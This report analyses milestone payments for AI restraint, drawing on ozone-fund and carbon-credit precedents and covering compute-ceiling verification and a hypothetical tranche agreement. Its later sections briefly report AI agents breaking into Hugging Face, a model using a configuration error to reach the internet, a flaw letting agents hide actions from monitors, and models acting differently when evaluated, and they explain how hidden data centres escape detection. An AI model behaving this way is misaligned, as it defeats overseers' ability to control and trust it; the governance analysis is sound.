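Elisabeth Paul argued in a 2015 article that performance-based aid would probably not fulfil its promises. Paul Clist was similarly cautious in 2016 because the approach depends so heavily on the quality of the performance measure. His 2019 review of the approach's first decade found no evidence that large projects of this kind led to more innovation or autonomy. They succeeded about as often as other aid projects.

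Donors have also found it hard to change their habits. The European Commission began to reform its adjustment aid in the late 1990s so that payments would depend on outcomes, but a 2004 review, which Svensson cites, found that the Commission still did not use indicators of final impact.

The Fund's agreements suit this approach because a country's consumption is a single figure, officials already keep the necessary records, and the treaty would require the cuts even without the money. Clist's findings are compatible with the Fund's success, but they are a reason to doubt that its method would work as well where measurement is poor.

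### Carbon credits for HFC-23

If a payer buys out polluters, people may start or expand polluting businesses in order to sell them. The best evidence for this comes from HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a project in a developing country earned a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent it kept out of the air, and buyers in rich countries could count the credits towards their emissions targets.

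The scheme counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A plant whose waste gas equalled 3 per cent of its HCFC-22 output could therefore earn 351 credits for each tonne of HCFC-22. Schneider and Graichen warned that even at US$3 a credit, the income would cut the cost of making HCFC-22 by about 60 per cent. By November 2010, 19 such projects had received 52 per cent of all CDM credits, according to the UNFCCC's *Executive summary of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues (AM0001)*.

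The scheme had two safeguards. It limited the HCFC-22 production eligible for credits to the plant's highest annual output between 2000 and 2004. It also capped the waste rate at 3 per cent or the plant's lowest yearly rate in that period, whichever was lower.

Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) examined 163 monitoring reports from these projects. Most plants ran at or just above the waste rate for which they could claim credits. Two plants produced much less waste gas per tonne during periods when they could claim no credits because they had reached their yearly production cap. At one of them, the rate was 1.1 per cent during such a period. Another plant made 15–20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached the cap, then cut back or shut down, and resumed on the first day of its next crediting year.

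A plant that makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 produces 300 tonnes of HFC-23 at a waste rate of 3 per cent, but only 110 tonnes at 1.1 per cent. The extra 190 tonnes would earn about 2.2 million credits, or US$6.7 million at US$3 per credit, before the cost of destroying the gas.

In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, Schneider (2011) also found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits. He concluded that the scheme's rules appeared to be the main influence on how much HCFC-22 these plants made.

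The UN panel that reviewed the rules accepted the findings about particular plants but found that some others behaved in the opposite way. A plant that stopped production on reaching its cap might have scheduled its annual maintenance for that time. The panel also doubted that plants made HCFC-22 mainly for the waste gas, because demand for HCFC-22 was much larger than the production eligible for credits. Fourteen of the 19 plants had their highest output in the last baseline year, which could mean that owners had inflated it or that the market was growing. The panel still recommended revising the rules because they could credit plants for more gas than the plants would otherwise have produced.

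Resources for the Future, a US think tank, later studied 12 projects in China and Mexico between 2006 and 2013. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* reports that under-crediting at some plants probably offset most of the over-crediting at others. If so, the scheme did little harm to total emissions. But the owner of an over-credited plant still profits from producing extra waste gas.

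Russia shows what can happen without such caps. It took part in Joint Implementation, a parallel scheme for countries with their own Kyoto targets, in which the host government usually approved the credits. Schneider and Anja Kollmuss studied four Russian plants that destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), another powerful greenhouse gas. All four increased their waste gas after joining the scheme. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) reports that the SF6 waste rate at one plant rose from a historical level of about 2 per cent to 16.9 per cent. Three of the plants had operated under safeguards that Russia then removed, and the fourth never had any. Together, the four plants earned 54 million of the 863 million credits issued under the scheme.

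### A threat the payer will not carry out

Better baselines may not be enough to stop a scheme from paying for harmful projects. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Calel, 2011), a comment on Schneider's article, uses a simple game to show that such payments can occur even with exact knowledge of what would have happened without the projects.

Suppose a proposed plant would be worth building only if it received credits. It would emit 100 tonnes a year, or 10 tonnes with an incinerator that the owner would install only for the credits. If the owner put the money into another business, emissions would be 5 tonnes. The scheme's board wants the lower emissions, so it announces that it will refuse credits for such plants. But once the plant is running, refusing credits would leave emissions at 100 tonnes, while paying would reduce them to 10, so the board pays. The owner expects this and builds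 the plant, and emissions are twice what they would have been without the scheme.

Calel argues that repeating the game does not help, because owners do best by always building. This seems too pessimistic, since an owner who kept being refused payment would earn less than in the other business and would eventually stop building. A board that could tolerate high emissions for a few years might gain a reputation for refusing, though it would have to defend those emissions in public.

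If a carbon scheme cannot commit itself to refusing, Calel suggests paying for the reductions through a multilateral fund. Such a fund can pay the cost of the work instead of a market price, and a smaller profit leaves less reason to create pollution for sale. EIA (2024) quotes the Multilateral Fund's estimate that it had spent US$0.07 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, about one-fortieth of the price of a US$3 credit. The estimate covers many chemicals and is not a price for destroying HFC-23. EIA raised the issue because governments were again discussing using carbon credits to finance work on ozone-depleting chemicals and HFCs.

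### The Fund's cut-off date

The Fund also limits which factories it will pay to convert. In April 2010 the Executive Committee decided not to finance the conversion of any HCFC manufacturing capacity installed after 21 September 2007. The parties had agreed in September 2007 to speed up the HCFC phase-out, so anyone who built a factory later knew that HCFCs would be phased out. Because the cutoff date had already passed when the Committee set it, companies could not build new factories to qualify for funding.

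Suppose a foam maker has one production line from 2005 that uses 50 tonnes of HCFCs a year and another from 2009 that uses 30. The Fund can pay to convert the first but not the second. All 80 tonnes still count towards the national limit, so the government has a reason to discourage new lines that it may later have to close at its own expense.

The rule is weak because the Committee had changed its mind before. In 2007 the parties asked it to revise its rules on factories built after 1995. An earlier decision had ruled out future funding where the Fund's own projects had replaced CFCs with HCFCs. Yet in 2010 the Committee agreed to pay the full eligible cost of a second conversion if a country needed it to meet its limits up to 2020, or if the conversion was among the country's most cost-effective options. For other second conversions it would pay only for installation, trials and training.

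This was probably sensible, because countries could not meet their limits without converting some of those factories. But it is also an example of Calel's problem, because a company that builds a factory today can hope that the Committee will move the cut-off again once national compliance depends on that factory.

Cut-off dates can also protect old equipment. The CDM accepted only HCFC-22 plants that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004. Carbon Market Watch's *Digression* (2010) pointed out that the Fund was likely to close these older plants first, so the CDM was paying to keep plants running that the Fund was preparing to close. The Fund's own cut-off has less of this effect, because the Fund pays old factories to stop using HCFCs. UNFCCC (2011) set out options for dealing with new HCFC-22 plants seeking credits.

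### Conditions under which milestone payments have worked

- An inspector could measure the step at a known place. The IAEA accounted for Iran's uranium enriched up to 20 per cent to within a tenth of a kilogram.
- The recipient had an acceptable alternative to what it gave up. China's chemical companies could move from CFCs into HCFCs.
- A legal limit also covered companies that received no money. China's production quotas kept the remaining CFC plants from replacing the output of those that closed.
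- The instalments were small enough to limit what either side could lose. In 2014 Iran received its US$4.2 billion in eight payments, each tied to continued compliance.
- The recipient still had something to gain after the last payment. Iran completed its first HCFC agreement and went on to a second.
- The recipient could not earn more by first creating more of the problem. Under India's and China's CFC agreements, the total sum was fixed and national production had to stay under a falling ceiling.

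## Which AI limits could serve as verified milestones

The Multilateral Fund could pay for falling CFC consumption because factories and customs offices already recorded it. AI development has no equivalent figure. AI restraint here means a commitment by a state or company to forgo or limit specified AI development. Anyone paying for it would first have to choose what to measure. The main candidates are a ceiling on the size of a training run, a cap on chips or electricity, chips switched off under seal, and a ban on releasing a model before outsiders have evaluated it.

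### A ceiling on training runs

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. This number is the training compute, measured in FLOP, and it depends on how many chips are used, how fast they work and for how long. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible rate for an H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit. Ten thousand of them would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days and would take about 290 days to reach a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP.

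Proposals for AI agreements differ widely on how much compute they would allow for training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would prohibit training above a set total. These limits range from 10²⁴ FLOP, in the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), to 10²⁷ FLOP. A data centre that needed a year to reach the highest limit would pass the lowest in about nine hours.

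An inspector with access to a data centre's records could track the running total of training compute and see a breach coming, because the number of chips limits how fast the total can grow. Without that access, inspectors might discover a breach only when the developer released a suspiciously capable model, or never. The developer could also train in several stages, each below the ceiling, so the total has to include the compute used for any earlier model that a new one builds on.

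A developer can abandon this kind of restraint at any time, and the breach is hard to undo because a finished model is a file and no inspector can prove that every copy is gone. Withholding a tranche cannot reverse the training, whereas a country that exceeds its refrigerant limit can import less the next year.

### A cap on chips or power

A cap on chips comes closest to the Protocol's arithmetic. A country that starts the year with 400,000 chips, imports 90,000, exports 10,000 and scraps 30,000 ends it with 450,000. But an unrecorded shipment of chips matters for longer than one of refrigerants, because the chips keep working for years.

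Few companies make these chips, so a verifier could check a country's figures against the suppliers'. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. A verifier would probably notice a large breach before the chips were running, since a new data centre needs a building, a power connection and cooling equipment. A few thousand extra chips in an existing hall would be much easier to miss. The owner can reverse the step by buying chips again, but only as fast as suppliers deliver them.

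The cap on chips also covers chips used to answer customers' questions, so a company would want more money to accept it than to give up a few very large training runs. A company allowed 100,000 chips could also still use all of them for one training run.

Electricity is easier to measure than chips, but newer chips do more work per watt, so a cap in megawatts allows more computation whenever the owner replaces old equipment. Two of the eight proposals would instead ban clusters capable of more than 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ operations a second. An H100's top speed is about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so those limits equal about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

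### Chips switched off or sealed

Chips that are switched off are the simplest to check. An inspector records the serial numbers, disconnects the racks and seals them, then uses a meter and a camera to confirm that nothing changes. The draft treaty uses shutdown as a fallback when its technical body cannot be sure what a group of chips is doing. The owner must then power them off, and inspectors or other approved means keep confirming that they stay off. Inspectors would learn of a broken seal within hours if the instruments report continuously, and otherwise at their next visit.

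The owner can restart sealed chips within days, much as Iran could have restarted its idle centrifuges. Destroying chips is permanent, but the owner can buy replacements unless a cap prevents it. Owners would also offer their oldest chips first, just as auctions to cut production attract plants that are about to close. A company due to scrap 50,000 chips could collect payment for sealing them and lose almost nothing. Paying by computing speed instead of per chip would only partly reduce this problem.

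### Evaluation before release

Under the last candidate, the payer checks which came first, an outside evaluator's report or the release of a model. Anyone can see a public release on the day it happens. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not copies that others have downloaded.

The harder problem is that a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught this attack, because the danger arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, warns that a model might also sabotage its successor before release. A useful milestone would therefore have to cover internal deployment, where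 only staff and any evaluators working among them could see a breach of the limit.

Evaluations of this kind are possible. In February and March 2026, the non-profit METR assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

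However, the payer presumably wants a model that is safe to release, not just a completed evaluation. A company could complete every required test, collect its payment and release a dangerous model, unless the agreement also set a standard that the model had to pass. Apollo and OpenAI also found in earlier work that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated.

### Following chips from the factory

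Most of these milestones depend on knowing where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a chain of custody in which each firm documents the components it stores and passes on. Inspectors at chip factories would confirm how many chips each factory can make and look for unauthorised production. If a factory ships 50,000 chips to a country whose data centres hold 46,000 of them, and the government can present another 1,500 that failed, it still has to account for the other 2,500.

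A register that starts today would miss the chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The data centres Epoch identified held only 15 per cent of the total, though Epoch looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining chips, but that about a million would stay unaccounted for. Together, those million chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days, though there is no evidence that one owner holds them all.

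The first declaration would therefore matter as much as a baseline does under the Protocol. But here a country would gain by declaring too few chips, because it could use the undeclared ones freely.

### Checking what the chips compute

Counting chips does not reveal whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, describe ways to find out without exposing the developer's secrets. One of them works roughly like this:

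1. The data centre's owner declares each large job and keeps the code, the data and intermediate copies of the model.
2. Power meters and other sensors record the chips' activity, from which the verifier estimates how much computing they did.
3. The verifier repeats a sample of the declared work on a small cluster that both sides trust. If the results match, the declaration was probably true.
4. The verifier adds up the declared jobs and compares them with the total from the sensors.

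If the sensors measure 3 × 10²⁵ operations in a month and the declared jobs add up to 2.4 × 10²⁵, the owner has to account for the other 6 × 10²⁴. The check works like the one on carbon tetrachloride in a CFC plant, but measurement error is a bigger problem. A site with 100,000 chips performs about 10²⁶ operations a month. Sensors accurate to within 10 per cent could miss 10²⁵ of them, which is enough for ten runs at the draft treaty's ceiling. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to uses of thousands of chips over several months, partly because small violations are hard to tell from noise.

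Devices that intercept data passing between chips could provide a second check, as could features inside the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would report their location, measure their own workload or refuse to join a cluster above a certain size. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a separate processor that would block any operation that took a training run over the ceiling. It would also block the merging of smaller runs to close the loophole of training in stages.

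Such a device would prevent a breach instead of reporting it, so the payer would need penalties much less. But somebody has to control it, and governments may not want chips that a foreign authority could disable. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which advocates a "pause button" built partly on these devices, acknowledges that the technical mechanisms vary in maturity and tamper resistance.

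Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews may be the quickest sources of evidence to use, since they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as ready to implement. The effectiveness of both methods depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

| Method | What already exists | What is missing or untested |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Records of owners for about three-quarters of frontier chips | A register that follows each chip to its site |
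| On-site inspectors and cameras | Routine use at nuclear sites | Agreed access to AI data centres |
| Satellite images | One study that found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample | A reliable way to find smaller or disguised sites |
| Power sensors and repeated workloads | Detailed designs | Suitable sensors, trusted clusters and tests for faked records |
| Devices in or beside chips | Basic security features in some chips | Vetted designs, and chips that can enforce a ceiling |
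| Whistleblowers and interviews | Precedents in other fields | Evidence that they would expose a state's hidden project |

Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the methods based on chips and sensors until engineers make substantial progress on them. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but those answers are still on paper, some way from being equipment that rival governments have tried to break.

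### Looking for hidden data centres

China's undeclared CFC-11 workshops escaped checks that began with a list of known plants, and a hidden data centre could escape similar checks. Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection of undeclared sites to be the first part of verification to fail as the permitted amount of compute falls.

Data centres are recognisable in satellite images mostly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and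 Barten warn that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records can narrow the search for hidden data centres. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit. Inspectors would also have to rule out cryptocurrency mines, smelters and other users with steady demand. A hidden site drawing 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 chips, would be hard to distinguish from millions of ordinary commercial customers.

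Whether small sites matter depends on the ceiling. The table assumes the same speed per chip as before.

| Hidden H100s | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 100 | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

A lower compute ceiling might be safer if everyone obeyed it, but outsiders would have much more trouble detecting violations. A thousand chips in an unremarkable building can exceed a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. Exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP takes either several years or a site that satellites can probably recognise.

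A government that hides its work might exceed even the looser ceiling undetected. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out concealed sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, and the largest of these would reach 10²⁶ in a month. If the register of new chips works, though, finding hidden sites is mainly a problem at the start of an agreement, because they cannot easily grow or replace their equipment afterwards.

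### Why a compute cap loosens every year

The harm done by a tonne of CFC-11 stays about the same from year to year, so an ODP tonne meant the same at the end of an agreement as at the beginning. But the same number of FLOPs can train a more capable model over time, because researchers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with fewer operations.

If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years a fixed compute cap *C* allows the capability that originally required *C* × *g*ᵗ. To hold capability steady, the cap would have to fall to *C* ÷ *g*ᵗ. The table starts from 10²⁶ FLOP and uses three assumed growth rates, the last of which is very fast.

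| Assumed yearly gain in efficiency | What the fixed cap allows after two years, in original FLOP | Cap that would hold capability steady after two years | Cut needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 67% |
| 6 times | 36 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 83% |
| 16 times | 256 × 10²⁶ | 3.9 × 10²³ | 94% |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a compute cap would have to fall about as much each year as developing countries' HCFC limits fell in 12 years. With yearly cuts, a cap set correctly in January would be three to sixteen times too loose by the following January. Quarterly cuts of 24 per cent at the threefold rate, or 36 per cent at the sixfold rate, would follow the change more closely but require four times as many decisions.

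The two sides would also have to agree on how fast to lower the cap. Chemists can measure how much ozone a substance destroys, but no comparable instrument measures algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency gains may differ between tasks, and developers keep their best methods secret. If an agreement cut the cap to a third of its level each year while efficiency improved sixfold a year, the cap would allow eight times the original capability after three years, even if everyone complied.

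Falling caps then make hidden sites harder to find. At the outset, 10,000 chips need 290 days to train a model at the limit. After two years of threefold annual gains, about 1,100 of the same chips could train an equally capable model in that time, or about 280 with sixfold gains. Satellites could recognise the site needed when the parties signed, but probably not the smaller one needed two years later. Faster chips would shrink the site further, as would methods for training one model across distant sites over slow connections, a trend that Koopmanschap and Barten also list.

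Capping or sealing chips has the same weakness. If efficiency triples each year, 10,000 chips released after two years in storage can do what 90,000 could have done when they went in. The payer has bought a delay, during which the idle chips have become more dangerous.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

The kinds of restraint AI companies promised in 2026 show how much an outsider could have confirmed. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and strengthened its security. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

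OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If a payer had rewarded OpenAI for each day of the pause and relied on the company's public statements, it would have kept paying for 22 days after training resumed, twice the length of the pause.

A power meter might not have settled the matter either, because chips keep drawing electricity when a company moves them from training a new model to serving customers. A verifier would have needed the workload records or a person on site. Outsiders were in a similar position with the security repairs. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that could have let AI agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two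 groups that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

The 11-day pause was also a poor candidate for payment because OpenAI had its own reason to pause and needed to do so even without being paid.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

The pledges to admit outside evaluators have produced more results that others can check. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, pledged such access in September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems.

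Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team access of this kind and that METR would publish its results. It also said evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Because the announcement is Anthropic's own, METR's first report under the arrangement will be better evidence of how much access the team has.

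OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the work:

- Apollo will examine whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training by trial and reward.
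- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

The assessors' access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The limit matters because interviews and whistleblowers are among the few verification methods that are ready to use.

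The assessments are also short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) provides for six people over four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* provides for six weeks. Training will continue after the assessors leave. OpenAI chose the assessors and can redact confidential information from their reports. It therefore has more control over its reviewers than Iran's government has over its verifier, which UNDP selects. In return, Apollo secured the right to explain publicly what limits OpenAI placed on its work, so readers can at least judge how much to trust a favourable report.

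*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of partners but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, though the programme still goes well beyond testing a finished model shortly before release. For a payer, the larger gap is that none of the four projects checks a numerical limit. METR's team will be close to the largest training run and might be able to confirm its compute from the records, but OpenAI has made no promise about the size of that run.

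Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims made by the developer. This approach would suit milestone payments fairly well, since records could confirm or refute a claim such as "no model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP since January." However, Apollo's concern is loss of control over AI systems, and its evaluators would need different skills and different access to audit compute.

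### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the president called the approach "self-policing".

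The accord does not limit training compute, chips or releases. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord has no penalties and no supervising agency, and that it does not specify who the auditors are or what they must test. Two auditors could therefore examine different things and both report that a company had complied.

The companies have since accepted some deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would form the internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they will also aim to have board committees review compliance by 31 January.

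These steps are milestones in a loose sense, and they are easy to verify. A signed contract proves that a company has hired an auditor, and minutes prove that a committee has met. But like the training courses in a refrigerant plan, they do not guarantee the outcome, because a company could meet every date in the accord while training larger models than before.

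## A draft payment agreement for AI restraint, tested

No published proposal for an AI agreement appears to include tranche payments tied to verified milestones. Several would give states money, chips, computing time or access to AI models in return for accepting limits. But these are benefits of membership, and a state would keep them unless the other members expelled it.

### Proposals to reward states for accepting limits

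*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a group of states led by the United States and its allies. Members would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits, and keep advanced chips away from outsiders. The benefits, which could include cash, subsidised models or dedicated computing capacity, would compensate members for the cost of regulation. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of AI hardware and software. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a similar "Secure Chips Agreement", under which a state could import advanced chips only if it had a certified system for regulating frontier AI.

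Expulsion is hard to use against a small breach. If a company in one member state exceeds a limit by 5 per cent, the group can either cut off the whole country or do nothing. A payer that uses tranches can instead deduct a few million dollars.

Other proposals use benefits mainly to attract members. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) would concentrate advanced research in one international body and offer economic benefits even to members without access to the research. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that sharing AI resources could persuade states behind the frontier to sign a safety treaty. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* introduces restrictions in stages, starting with transparency measures, and its response to open violations begins with diplomacy and economic sanctions.

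Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. Its main deal is between the United States and China. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), other countries would follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. The article calls this offer "a nice gesture" and not strictly necessary, because no other country could do much with AI anyway.

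The restrained party can also give benefits to its rival. In one scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, China threatens war over a US lead in AI, and the United States agrees to slow down under Chinese monitoring. China might also get older American models or a share of US economic growth.

Michel Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* comes closest to proposing tranches. It suggests that the United States and other states take small, reversible steps before making larger commitments. Each side could also put something valuable into escrow, held by a neutral party, and lose it by breaking the agreement. An international body like the IAEA could verify compliance, and the parties could check on each other. But Justen does not attach sums to the steps.

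*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), the broadest survey of such schemes, also sets out the case against them. Markets may spread AI's benefits without any agreement. Governments may not deliver what they promise; in 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid. Sharing could put dangerous capabilities in more hands, rivalry could limit what the leading states are willing to share, and powerful states could use the benefits to coerce weaker ones. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) likewise stresses that these exchanges take place between unequal parties.

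*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A contains "only half of a deal", with much detail on how to make computing visible and keep each side able to destroy the other's computing, but almost none on how the parties would make decisions. A payment agreement must specify this, because someone has to decide every quarter whether to release the money.

### A hypothetical agreement with a host state

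The agreement below is hypothetical, and all its figures are illustrative. It involves a state whose data centres hold 200,000 H100-equivalent chips, mostly rented to foreign companies. The state has no leading AI developer, but its government or one of its tenants could try a large training run. A group of governments offers the state US$600 million to prevent such a run.

| Clause | Terms |
|---|---|
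| Training ceiling | 10²⁶ FLOP per model in the first quarter, falling by 24% each quarter to 4.9 × 10²⁴ in the twelfth |
| Chip cap | 200,000 H100 equivalents, all at registered sites |
| Verifier | An inspection body that answers to a board with equal votes for the payers and the host |
| Tranches | Twelve quarterly payments of US$35 million, each due 30 days after the quarter ends if the verifier confirms compliance |
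| Escrow | The payers deposit US$600 million on signature, and the host deposits US$60 million |
| Penalty for a declared excess | 2 × US$35 million × (excess ÷ ceiling) |
| Penalty for a concealed run | Loss of the final payment and the host's deposit, with later tranches frozen |
| Final payment | US$180 million, if the host keeps to the last ceiling for one more year |
| Withdrawal | Four months' notice and loss of the final payment |

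The host receives nothing in advance because it does not have to finance any conversions. Before it receives the first tranche, inspectors must also match its chip register against suppliers' sales records. The final payment, 30 per cent of the total, comes after the strictest limit has been in force for a year, whereas Iran's HCFC agreement paid everything before its last limit began. The host must license large training runs under its own law, because most of the chips belong to companies that receive none of the money.

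The falling ceiling offsets a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency. The cap counts computing speed, so replacing old chips with faster ones uses more of the allowance.

The notice period follows a recommendation in Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Finke considered how long a state outside the agreement would need to build a data centre big enough to catch up. The quickest frontier site so far took about four months to build. But this host already has its 200,000 chips, which together could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. The ceiling and the inspections therefore have to stay in force throughout the notice period.

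Finke also recommends a fixed term, after which a new organisation, set up at the start, specifies when AI development can safely proceed. The draft could use the same arrangement at the end of its fourth year. However, developers who know the end date can spend the last months preparing to expand as soon as the limits lapse.

### A small overshoot

In the third quarter, the ceiling is 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company restarts a failed training job, miscounts the work already done and finishes at 6.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It reports the error, and the verifier confirms the figure from the logs.

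The excess is 5 per cent of the ceiling, so the formula cuts the payment by US$3.5 million and the host receives US$31.5 million. The extra computing took about 2 million chip-hours, which cost the company about US$4 million at an assumed rental price of US$2 per chip-hour. The penalty therefore nearly doubles the cost of the excess. The government can recover the money from the company through its training licence.

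A rich company might treat a penalty this small as a fee and willingly pay it. The draft could double the penalty for each further breach within a year. The first penalty should stay mild, since a company that expects a severe one for an honest mistake has more reason to alter its logs.

### A late report

At the end of the fourth quarter, one operator does not deliver five weeks of workload records for a site with 20,000 chips. Under the Fund's agreements, late paperwork only delays a tranche. Here the missing records could hide a breach, so the verifier first calculates the most computing the site could have done in those weeks.

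In five weeks, 20,000 chips can perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. That is below the quarter's ceiling of 4.4 × 10²⁵, so the site could not have trained a forbidden model from scratch in the missing time. It could have produced one by training an existing model further. The verifier therefore has to check the models already stored there. If none could have been used this way, the payers hold the tranche until the records arrive and then pay it in full. At 4 per cent interest, a five-week delay costs the host about US$134,000.

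If the records for all 200,000 chips were missing, the total could be as high as 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations, more than five times the ceiling. The verifier should then treat the gap as a suspected breach and seal the chips until the host can account for them. If the verifier is late, the bank should pay the host on time, subject to later correction.

### A hidden run found after six months

At the start of the fourth quarter, the host's government begins training a model on 20,000 undeclared chips, split between four sites. Each site draws about 5 megawatts, which makes it hard to recognise from space. The training run passes the compute limit after about nine weeks. An employee reports the project six months after it begins, when it has used about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly four times the current ceiling.

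The host has received four tranches totaling US$140 million, including one for a quarter when it was cheating. It now loses the final payment and its deposit, a total of US$240 million. The other eight tranches, worth US$280 million, stay frozen until it seals the sites, gives the verifier every copy of the model it admits having, and completes two quarters without a breach.

The payers could instead confiscate everything. That would deter the host more strongly beforehand, but once the run was discovered, the host would have no financial reason to stop.

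Even so, this agreement would deter only modest projects. The hidden computing would cost about US$175 million at the assumed rental price. If the government thinks it has an even chance of being caught, its expected penalty is US$120 million. Cheating is therefore worthwhile if the government values the model at more than about US$295 million, leaving aside staff costs and any later sanctions. A company's commercial experiment might be worth less than that, but a military programme probably would not.

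### A model or discovery cannot be taken back

The host may have kept a copy of its model, and its researchers still know how they trained it. No later payment can change that. O'Keefe saw a related danger in benefit-sharing, since a state could leave the agreement and keep the computing power or models it had received.

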